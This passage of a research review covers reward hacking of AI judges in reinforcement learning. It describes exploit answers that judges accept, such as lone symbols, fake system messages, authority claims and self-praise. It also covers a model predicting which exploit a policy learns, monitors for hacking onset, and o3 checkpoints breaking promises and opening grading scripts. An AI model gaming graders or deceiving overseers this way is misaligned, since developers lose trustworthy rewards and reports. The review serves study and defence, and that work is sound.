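| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
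| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Tests on ordinary answers would not have revealed this, because Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders nearly as closely as the best judge in the comparison did. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.88, and the best judge's was 0.91.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges accept a colon as the solution to a math problem because they sometimes solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. Judges accepted far fewer math answers when the researchers removed the question from the prompt, which supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On general reasoning questions from the NaturalReasoning set, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

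The prompt also helps explain why the two tables seem to disagree. Qwen2.5-72B accepted lone symbols 0.4% of the time in Huang and colleagues' test, but 70% to 87% of the time on the harder mathematics problems here. Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt for judges like this one and told them to reject nonsense. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a judge and its prompt together, and may change if either one does.

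Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably protect against the exploits. Their average success rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% on Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% on Qwen2.5-7B. Banning the known phrases would not be enough, because similar phrases also work. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to three of their openers, and the six they tried succeeded on GPT-4o at average rates between 5% and 26%, depending on the question set.

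Fine-tuning the judge worked better in these static tests. The researchers added 20,000 empty opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary grading examples, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers. Most of the improvement seems to come from the ordinary examples, because a judge trained on those alone accepted only 1.1%. The added sentences mainly helped in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

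Fine-tuning a judge can also backfire. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to grade mathematics, producing the R1-Distill-Verifier in the first table. The new judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The researchers then used it in GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B, where it graded only the answers that the rules rejected. After about 450 steps the training reward jumped, and GPT-4o's score for the policy later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In one example, the judge interpreted a lone bracket as a set containing the right number and marked it correct.

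The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, barely above the 55.0 reached by training with the rule-based checker alone, and accuracy then collapsed. In a run on general science questions, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's score after about 200 steps. The policy scored 35.9 on a graduate-level science test, compared with 36.4 before training and 41.4 after training with the rule-based checker.

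The policy did not learn the tricks that this judge accepted most often. Claims of authority worked 35.0% of the time and fake system messages 32.5%, but random characters worked only 10.6%, tenth among the 13 families. Before fine-tuning, the judge accepted random characters twice as often, yet no exploit appeared in the training run that used that version. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin point out in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) that static tests don't measure how often a policy produces each kind of answer.

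Newer judges can be much harder to fool, but a low average acceptance rate may hide one exploit that works often. Lyu and colleagues tested two recent Qwen models with one answer from each of 14 exploit families. Qwen3.8-27B accepted an empty opener on 1.5% of problems, a one-word claim on 0.4%, and nothing else. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one symbol on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else.

### Formatting that looks authoritative

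A judge that rewards headers and bullet points is clearly wrong when they lead it to mark an incorrect answer as correct. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) documents a training run in which this seems to have happened.

Su was training models to decline unanswerable questions without losing their ability in mathematics and general question answering. The project trained each of four models with four different mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. GPT-4o graded the question-answering responses using the reference answer and long instructions with worked examples. One run trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. For about 400 steps, its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions held out from training, stayed near 5%. It then rose to about 95% within a few hundred steps. Judged accuracy on HotpotQA rose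 from about 30% to about 95% over the same period.

Such a sudden gain on questions outside the training data looked suspicious, so Su took 150 SimpleQA responses from the end of training and checked whether each contained the reference answer or its significant words. GPT-4o had marked 31.3% of the 150 correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference. (The post's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the "correct" responses, but its table shows that it is a share of all 150.) Of the responses GPT-4o accepted, 85% lacked the reference. The post does not explain why this final sample scored so far below the 95% peak.

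Word matching is a crude test because it misses correct answers that are worded differently. In the three other runs and models that Su lists, 12% to 33% of accepted answers also failed it, though each figure is based on fewer than ten answers. The 85% is still far higher. The trained model had not learned more facts, since its responses contained the reference slightly less often than the base model's (6.7% against 8.0%).

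Su next tested whether GPT-4o's grading was inconsistent. Five repeat gradings of the same responses gave an average of 33.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and at least 95% of items received the same grade every time, so the error was a stable bias.

Reading the responses showed what had changed. They had become longer, with headers, bold text, bullet points and labelled sections. On HotpotQA, 59% used headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section of background facts, compared with at most 13%. To isolate the effect of layout, Su had another model reformat existing responses without changing their answers, and GPT-4o graded them again. The table shows the percentage of SimpleQA responses that GPT-4o marked correct:

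| Qwen3-4B version | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by a newer OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Trained on a mixture | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |

Su concludes that GPT-4o favours structured answers and that the trained policy had already found a style close to the best available. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because GPT-4o's reformatting still added 10 points to the trained policy's score. The post reports no check that the reformatted answers kept the same content, and a reformatting model that sometimes added a correct fact would raise scores too. Layout alone raised the untrained model's score only to 17–20%, so the invented background sections may also have helped raise scores.

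Su does not test why the other 15 runs stayed normal. Mixing the rewards probably helped, because the question-answering judge graded at most 45% of the prompts in the mixed runs and none in the runs on mathematics alone. But three other models also trained only on HotpotQA with the same judge and never showed the jump. The bias was also exploitable in the other Qwen3-4B runs, since reformatting raised their scores. With one reported run per combination, chance may have determined which policy learned to exploit it.

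Su later replaced the judge's instructions with a five-line prompt to check only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has seen no hacking in many more runs since. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because most runs were normal under the old prompt too. The new judge also grades both training and evaluation, so its biases would raise both scores.

### Literal compliance without substance

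The last kind of exploit works even when the judge makes no mistake. If a request asks for a title in double angle brackets and the check looks only for the brackets, a response that copies the placeholder word "title" passes. Guo, Liang and colleagues (*IFDECORATOR*, 2025) found four patterns of this kind while training models to follow instructions: copied placeholders, lists of dummy entries, words or letters repeated to satisfy a count, and section markers without real sections.

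The printed examples come from training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One prompt supplied a passage about sport in the English city of Plymouth, asked which basketball team was based there, and required at least two placeholders in square brackets. The response was full of bracketed words and never named the team. Another prompt asked for the sentiment of a restaurant review and required two phrases in italics. The response italicised the words "italic text" and didn't state the sentiment.

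These exploits mainly worked against scripted checks, though the full training reward also included a language-model judge with a checklist. Adding the judge's criteria reduced the gaming only slightly, probably because the judge was instructed to check one constraint at a time and disregard the others. No check tested whether the response did what the user wanted. Guo and colleagues added IntentCheck, a separate yes-or-no verdict on that question, which sets the whole reward to zero when the answer is no.

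To measure the gaming, they built *trip wires*, which are test instructions that invite a known shortcut. A trip wire based on the title example would count a hack whenever the response copied the placeholder. The results never enter the reward, so the policy gains nothing by avoiding detection. Suppose there are $n$ trip wires, each with its own list of exploit patterns. Let $h_i$ be 1 if the policy's response to trip wire $i$ matches at least one pattern on that list, and 0 if it matches none. The *Macro Hack Rate* is the average:

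$$\text{Macro Hack Rate} = \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n}{n}$$

If 30 of 200 responses match at least one pattern, the rate is 15%. A response that matches two patterns still counts once.

With scripts as the only reward, the hack rate peaked at 65.7%. Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck lowered the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%, and that it worked almost as well with a 7-billion-parameter model as with a 32-billion-parameter one. A KL penalty did not prevent the hacking. A policy trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval while its hack rate was high, so the IFEval score did not reveal the problem.

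The hack rate is best read as a lower bound, because it counts only the shortcuts somebody has already listed. A policy that switched from copying placeholders to an unlisted exploit would appear to have improved. Keeping the trip wires out of the reward means that training doesn't directly push the policy to avoid triggering them, but developers reintroduce some of that pressure when they choose between training runs by hack rate.

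## Which loophole a policy finds first

A policy trained against a judge usually learns to exploit only one or two weaknesses, even if the judge has many. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the exploits policies learned were not the ones the judge accepted most often, so what a policy learns depends on something besides the judge's error rate.

GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy has actually written. A pattern that the judge would always accept earns nothing if the policy never writes it, and a pattern that the policy writes constantly earns nothing if the judge always rejects it. Suppose the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, a share $p$ of them follow a certain exploit pattern (its *propensity*), and the judge accepts that pattern with probability $f$ (its false-positive rate). The expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step is then

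$$E = N\,p\,f$$

Lyu and colleagues call this the pattern's *exposure*, and predict that a policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

Their training runs use 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, so $N$ is 256. One of their judges, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accepts a claim of authority as a correct answer on 61% of problems and a claim with an empty justification on 90%. Suppose a policy produces the first in 4% of its responses and the second in 0.3%. Their exposures are

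$$256 \times 0.04 \times 0.61 \approx 6.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.003 \times 0.90 \approx 0.7$$

The claim of authority earns nine times as many rewards as the empty justification, though a static test would rank the empty justification as the worse problem. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no policy adopted a pattern whose exposure was below 1.92. By that standard, only the claim of authority is a serious risk of the two, at least early in training.

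### Testing the prediction with planted exploits

The policy in these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never games a judge on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns the researchers tracked, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted them all. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers to math problems, after replacing some of those answers with exploits.

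Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers. The researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy, so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage while the judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same. In ordinary training, a pattern's frequency and its false-positive rate can be hard to separate, for instance when a judge accepts a format that the policy already uses often.

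Before each run, the researchers measured the false-positive rates on 471 problems and the propensities on 4,000 responses, and recorded the resulting exposures. They then trained the policy for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as its only reward. The 36 main runs covered seven judges and included three control runs without planted exploits. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

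Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The table shows how well each measure predicted it. The last column, from the 24 runs with the four main judges, is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one:

| Measure | Ranked the first exploited pattern highest | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
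| Propensity | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |

The false-positive rate does nearly as well as exposure in the last column, probably because the judges almost always reject many of the patterns, and any sensible measure rules those out. The false-positive rate does much worse at distinguishing among the patterns that a judge often accepts. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

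These results also help explain why Huang and colleagues saw exploitation of a judge fine-tuned for accuracy but not of its less accurate base model. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against each judge. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems and an empty reasoning opener on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the base model. All three policies exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited the base model. It was also the only policy for which any pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92.

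The 12 runs are less independent than they look, because they start from only three versions of the policy. The planted exploits also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far more than anyone would expect by accident. The researchers therefore added six runs with new starting policies and only two planted patterns each, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose the pairs so that exposure would disagree with one of the other measures. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair:

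| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 |
| 1 | Claim with an empty justification | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 |
| 2 | Lone bracket | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 |
| 2 | Empty reasoning opener | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 |
| 3 | Claim with an empty justification | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 |
| 3 | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong pattern for the first two pairs, and propensity alone would have done so for the third. Exposure also predicted the result correctly in three of the four runs in which a rule blocked one pattern.

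Exposure also gives a rough idea of timing. If a habit spreads after the policy has collected a more or less fixed number of rewards for it, the waiting time should be inversely proportional to exposure. In the main runs, the first exploited patterns fit

$$t \approx 281\,E^{-1.03}$$

where $t$ is the training step at which exploitation sets in. The claim of authority in the worked example would take over at about step 43, and the empty justification only after about 400 steps. The forecasts are loose, with a 90% range from about half to nearly double the predicted step. In the six added runs, exploitation came about a third earlier than predicted.

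The fit also suggests that the 1.92 threshold depends partly on run length, and that longer training might let weaker patterns through. But the weaker patterns might just as easily die out first, because planted patterns became rarer during training unless the judge accepted them.

### Why hard prompts matter

Exposure counts how many rewards a pattern earns, but not how strongly each one changes the policy. Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the untrained policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, seven showed exploitation only in the hard run, and none only in the easy run. Some patterns did not spread on easy problems despite exposures as high as 9.4.

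GRPO's advantage formula, which favours rare successes, accounts for much of this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses in a group, and the standard deviation in the denominator includes the usual correction for small samples, an accepted response has the advantage

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted response has an advantage of about 1.87 when the acceptance rate $q$ is 0.20, and about 0.70 when $q$ is 0.64. An accepted exploit on a hard problem is often one of very few successes in its group, so each update reinforces it more than two and a half times as strongly as one on an easy problem.

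Rejections matter too. When the judge rejects an exploit, the response has a negative advantage of $-q$ divided by the same standard deviation. Averaging over acceptances and rejections gives the expected advantage of a pattern each time the policy writes it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}] = \frac{f(1-q) - (1-f)\,q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \frac{f - q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}$$

An exploit's expected advantage is positive only if the judge accepts the exploit more often than it accepts the policy's average response. The claim of authority, with $f = 0.61$, has an expected advantage of about +0.96 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones. Training should therefore make it slightly rarer on easy problems, no matter how often the policy writes it. The ranking accuracy rose from 0.974 to 0.993 when Lyu and colleagues replaced exposure with propensity multiplied by expected advantage.

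The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, and no run separated the effect of source from that of difficulty. Even without dividing by the standard deviation, an accepted exploit would be worth about twice as much on hard problems as on easy ones, so that step is at most part of the cause.

Rewarding a response only if it meets every criterion on a long checklist probably creates similar conditions, because few honest responses meet them all. Lyu and colleagues did not test checklists, however.

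The expected advantage also helps explain why the first exploit does not always last. As an exploit fills more of each group, $q$ rises towards that exploit's acceptance rate, and then only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can spread. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300, although its exposure before training had been only 0.89 to 1.46. In every run with a later exploit, the later exploit had the higher false-positive rate. A static test therefore predicts the first exploit poorly and the later one better, provided the policy still produces the later one. In one run the policy had stopped writing the second pattern by then, and the first exploit stayed.

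### Biases planted in a checklist judge

Wang and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and planted the weakness in the judge. Their test environment is called CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B grades each response against its checklist. A second copy looks for one chosen feature, such as self-praise, and the reward rises by 0.5 if it finds it:

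$$R = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the checklist score and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct and on HealthBench. They tried four features on each dataset, one per run.

They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two measures had each passed a threshold: the gap between the full reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common result.

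| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing phrases | – | none |
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
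| HealthBench | Three-part format | – | none |

The odds ratio is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is above 1 if the feature is more common in responses with a clean score above 0.5, and below 1 if it is more common in the others. On both datasets, features with lower ratios had later onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to appear in good answers, rewarding those answers also reinforces the feature, so the policy soon produces it more often. Self-praise appeared mostly in weaker answers, so the clean score discouraged it.

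That explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is initially. Wang and colleagues attribute the two runs without hacking to rarity: warm closings are unusual in the instruction-following tasks, and rigid formats are unusual in medical answers. This fits the exposure account well. The planted bias rewards a feature almost every time it appears, so the false-positive rate is close to 1 for all four features, and the differences in timing have to come mainly from propensity and from how much the feature lowers the clean score.

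Finding a bias and fully exploiting it depended on different things. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. On HealthBench, the share of responses containing the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. On VerInstruct, the share using the three-part format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

The researchers suspected that the format was hard for a small model to write. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the words, the closings and the self-praise 95% to 100% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made the onset earlier, from step 133 to step 70 for the words on HealthBench, but it did not help the model learn the format faster. The format still took about 140 steps to climb from 20% to 30%.

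All six runs ended with lower benchmark scores than clean training, which had no bonus, though the gap varied. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after clean training. It scored 27.3 after learning to use the rewarded words or format, and 23.7 after learning to praise itself. On HealthBench, the policy that learned to use the rewarded words still improved from 42.8 to 44.4, but clean training reached 47.4. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1.

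### Finding the onset in training logs

Because the onset is known in these runs, Wang and colleagues could test whether an AI agent can find it from the logs. The agents saw the prompts, responses, checklists and total scores at each step, but not the separate bonus. The researchers' own agent compares early and late responses, hypothesizes what changed, measures how common that feature is at several steps, and narrows down when it starts to rise.

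With Qwen3.5-plus as its underlying model, this agent detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where the onset was gradual and even the 12 threshold combinations placed it at different steps, from 301 to 443. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps depending on the model behind it. A simpler monitor, which read three responses and their reasoning at each of 16 fixed steps, failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs, and including the scores in its input did not help. A friendly closing looks harmless in a single response and is only visible as a problem when nearly every response has one.

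The best agent cost about five cents per run, which is cheap enough for routine use. But it was better at identifying when the policy's behavior changed than what had changed. In the HealthBench run that rewarded certain words, it diagnosed length inflation, although its evidence included the rewarded phrase. A developer who wrote a new criterion from that diagnosis would forbid long answers instead of the rewarded words. All six runs contained hacking, so the test can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features are also easier to spot than an invented fact would be.

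### When the policy reasons about its grader

The evidence for exposure comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on math problems with integer answers. The researchers set the propensities themselves, so the experiments do not show how a policy starts producing an exploit in ordinary training.

Contaminated training data is one possible source. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) uses a test environment where a model can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the program that checks it. When 1% of the examples copied from another model contained cheating, the behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning. That is less than the share of planted exploits in Lyu and colleagues' six added runs.

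Reasoning is another source of exploits, and it fits the theory less well. A policy that thinks about how its responses are graded could work out an exploit that it would hardly ever write by chance. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows how much deliberate search can matter. When Qwen 3 models were trained with reinforcement learning on coding problems with flawed checking programs, they learned to exploit the flaws very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

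The researchers then fine-tuned four models on examples of cheating and tested them on new kinds of exploit. Two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, were about equally able to cheat but differed in how readily they did it. When told to look for exploits, each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning itself makes models pay more attention to the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model aiming to please the grader and one aiming to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

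The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are how often the first and second copies use the style that the first copy's grader supposedly prefers, then $r_1 - r_2$ measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents set the grader against the users because a helpful model that read only about the grader might reasonably assume that users liked the same style.

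Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. All four were taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's preferences among users, leadership and the law changed much less.

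They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Some checkpoints also searched for grading scripts or opened them, in up to a third of responses on the tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. A policy that can read how it is graded does not have to find an exploit by chance.

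Højmark and colleagues predict that reward-seeking will grow as models learn more about their own situation, since a model that knows it is being graded can more easily discover that pleasing the grader increases its reward. But their measurements come from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain on two of the four main tests. They also did not test whether a more reward-seeking policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner.

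*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in the same training run, the model reasoned more and more about rewards and oversight, but its observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low. Thinking about the grader raises reward only if the model finds a real weakness in it, so the grader's false-positive rate still matters.

Even models that can reason may also find their first exploits by chance. In a 2026 post on early indicators of reward hacking, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on some kinds of coding exploit and watched for others. At an early checkpoint, the model's reasoning didn't mention exploiting or cheating in 62.5% of the 56 exploits found, compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later checkpoint. Most of the early exploits therefore looked accidental, and deliberate ones became common later. The order may differ in a real reinforcement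 learning run, because EleutherAI instead fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating.

If it does hold, a propensity measured before training could predict the first exploit but become outdated once the policy starts looking for others on purpose. Developers would have to measure the propensity again at later checkpoints. They would also have to look beyond a fixed list of patterns, because a policy that reasons about its grader may try an exploit nobody has listed.

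## Turning observed exploits into checklist items

To watch for exploits, developers need a list of patterns, and the obvious place to start is their own policy's outputs. An *exploit-derived item* is a criterion that forbids a trick seen in those outputs. For example, Viswanathan and colleagues added one to stop their policy from writing overviews instead of answers.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, give the clearest description of how to produce these items. They trained Rubicon-Preview at the Chinese company Ant Group, in several stages. In the first stages, which covered only a few skills, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. Their remedy, combined with the way Meta applied the same idea, amounts to a loop:

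1. Train the policy and store its responses with their scores.
2. Pick out responses with suspiciously high rewards.
3. Sort them into recurring patterns.
4. For each pattern, write a criterion general enough to apply to any prompt.
5. Add the criterion to every prompt's checklist and train again.

Suspicious responses are easy to pick out only while exploits score noticeably higher than honest work. After 600 training steps in one run from *OPD Before RL*, all eight responses received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so a high score no longer helped identify exploits. The researchers searched for keywords instead, which finds only claims whose wording someone has anticipated. Having a gold judge rescore a sample would catch more exploits but cost more.

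The sorting step determines how broad the new criterion will be. Suppose 40 suspicious responses end with a claim that they meet all the requirements. A developer could forbid that sentence, any statement about the response's own quality, or any text that is not part of the answer. The narrowest rule is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to get around. The broadest might catch exploits nobody has seen yet, but it would also penalise a warning the user would want to read.

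Sometimes the right repair is to rewrite an existing item. *CARE* (2026) separates flawed criteria, which need rewriting, from gaps in the checklist, which need a new constraint, and makes both repairs automatically during training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes the DR Tulu system, which likewise keeps generating rules against the hacking it detects. In the manual version of the loop, a person writes the items between runs, and each round requires another training run.

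### Meta's two added criteria

The best-documented example in instruction following is RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), a training method that He and colleagues at Meta developed alongside the AdvancedIF benchmark. They used it to train Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters. One fine-tuned copy of the same model wrote checklists for about 10,000 prompts, and another, trained to agree with human graders, judged the responses. A response earned a reward only if it met every item on its checklist.

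In early experiments, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its responses, and the judge gave them rewards they had not earned. He and colleagues then added the same two questions to every checklist:

- Is the response clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation"?
- Is the response complete, so that its last sentence is not cut off?

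One of the paper's examples suggests why the second question helps guard against self-praise. A teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The policy trained without the two criteria writes five jokes, most of them followed by a note in brackets about the requirements the joke meets. It adds a paragraph about how well the set follows the request. Then it revises the second joke, prints the whole set again, announces a final version, prints the set a third time, and is starting over when the text breaks off. A policy that keeps rewriting until it runs out of space leaves a sentence unfinished, which the second question would catch.

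The policy trained with both criteria writes one introductory line and five jokes. The criteria "fully address this issue in our experiments", according to He and colleagues. Their evidence is qualitative. They describe what the policy tends to write with and without the criteria and print this one pair of responses. They do not count self-praising responses in either run or give a benchmark score for the run without the criteria.

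The pair also shows that a response without self-praise is not necessarily better. The self-praising response says that about half of its jokes involve fruit or vegetables, when four of the five do. In the clean response all five do, so it follows that instruction slightly less well. The added criterion removed the false claim, but the response still has too many jokes about fruit or vegetables.

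In the paper's main result, RIFL raised the share of AdvancedIF prompts on which the model met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%. On MultiChallenge, another test of multi-turn conversation, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3. A different judge, o3-mini, graded both benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the gains come from fooling the training judge. The 6.7-point gain on AdvancedIF is therefore reasonable evidence for training with checklists, but it is almost no evidence about the two added items. Both comparisons are between the untrained model and the complete method, so they also include the effects of the generated checklists, the trained judge and reinforcement learning itself. AdvancedIF's checklists also cover only what the user asked for, and self-praise doesn't break any of those instructions. Each figure comes from a single run, because training took 32 nodes of H100 processors,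 which was too much computing to repeat.

Another example in the paper leaves unclear how much the items can do without a good judge. For the dragon-themed party invitation, He and colleagues print the response of a policy whose judge was Llama 4 Maverick without fine-tuning. The response falls into the same loop, repeatedly counting its exclamation marks, finding the wrong number and rewriting the invitation. They don't say whether that run's checklists included the two added criteria. If so, the criteria failed with the weaker judge; otherwise, either the missing criteria or the weaker judge could explain the loop.

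He and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section, where they expect new exploits to appear as models and judges change.

### Other developers' checks

Two other developers also wrote rules against self-praise. Meta's criterion leaves the judge to decide what counts as weird or very verbose, while the Rubicon check defines two offences: praise for the user's question at the start of a response, and praise for the response itself. For the first, the judge flags the opening sentence only if it praises the user's question itself. "This is a great question" counts, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not. For the second, the judge searches the whole text for favourable statements about "this response", assurances about its completeness or sources, and bold labels followed by approval. The judge must copy out whatever it flags.

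Huang, Zhuang and colleagues call this a "deterministic heuristic filter", but the prompt they print is written for a language model, which can make mistakes like any other judge. Precise definitions should at least make its verdicts more consistent. They also leave obvious gaps, since a compliment in the second sentence, for example, does not count as opening praise.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes two sets of checks. In training for instruction following, code checks what it can and a judge handles the rest. An additional "hack-check layer" looks for responses that falsely claim to have followed the instructions. This sounds close to Meta's criterion but is harder to apply, because the check has to work out whether the response complies, which is what the judge was getting wrong. A ban on all self-assessment only requires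 recognising the words, but it also penalises true statements.

Moonshot's other rules show that such a ban can have side effects. For open-ended tasks, Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own responses, partly using rules meant to eliminate reward hacking. One rule forbids opening compliments, and another forbids any sentence that explains why the response is good or how it fulfils the request. The report acknowledges that the rules also penalise disclaimers and phrases like "I might be wrong", so the model may sometimes sound more certain than it should. Neither rule, as printed, forbids hedging, so either the printed rules are summaries or the model applies them more broadly than they are worded. The model can also weigh the rules against its own preferences.

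An added check can also concern the form of a response rather than its claims. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that use email, calendar and messaging apps on a simulated phone. Its grader compares the agent's actions with a reference solution. It requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to compare free text. When the researchers used this grader as a reward, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. In one task, it had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It sent convoluted template commands that never named anyone, and the language-model judge accepted them.

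The researchers added a style check that applies to every task. They report that this fixed the problem and prevented further hacking in follow-up experiments, but they give no figures. With a style check, the judge can see that a message is mostly code without knowing the right answer. The paper reports a precision of 0.99 for the whole grading system on 450 hand-labelled runs, meaning that 99% of the runs the system accepted were real successes. Those runs came from agents based on various models, and the paper does not say that any of them had been trained against the system. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the style check works in training.

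In coding, developers can sometimes block an exploit instead of grading it. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for command-line work, describes blocking rules based on hacking the developers had observed. The rules stop an agent from fetching an existing solution or reading hidden tests. The agent receives a notice that the operation is blocked, so it can continue with the task. Automatic rules and a language-model judge then audit the finished runs. The developers exclude confirmed cheating from training and use the cases they find to improve the rules.

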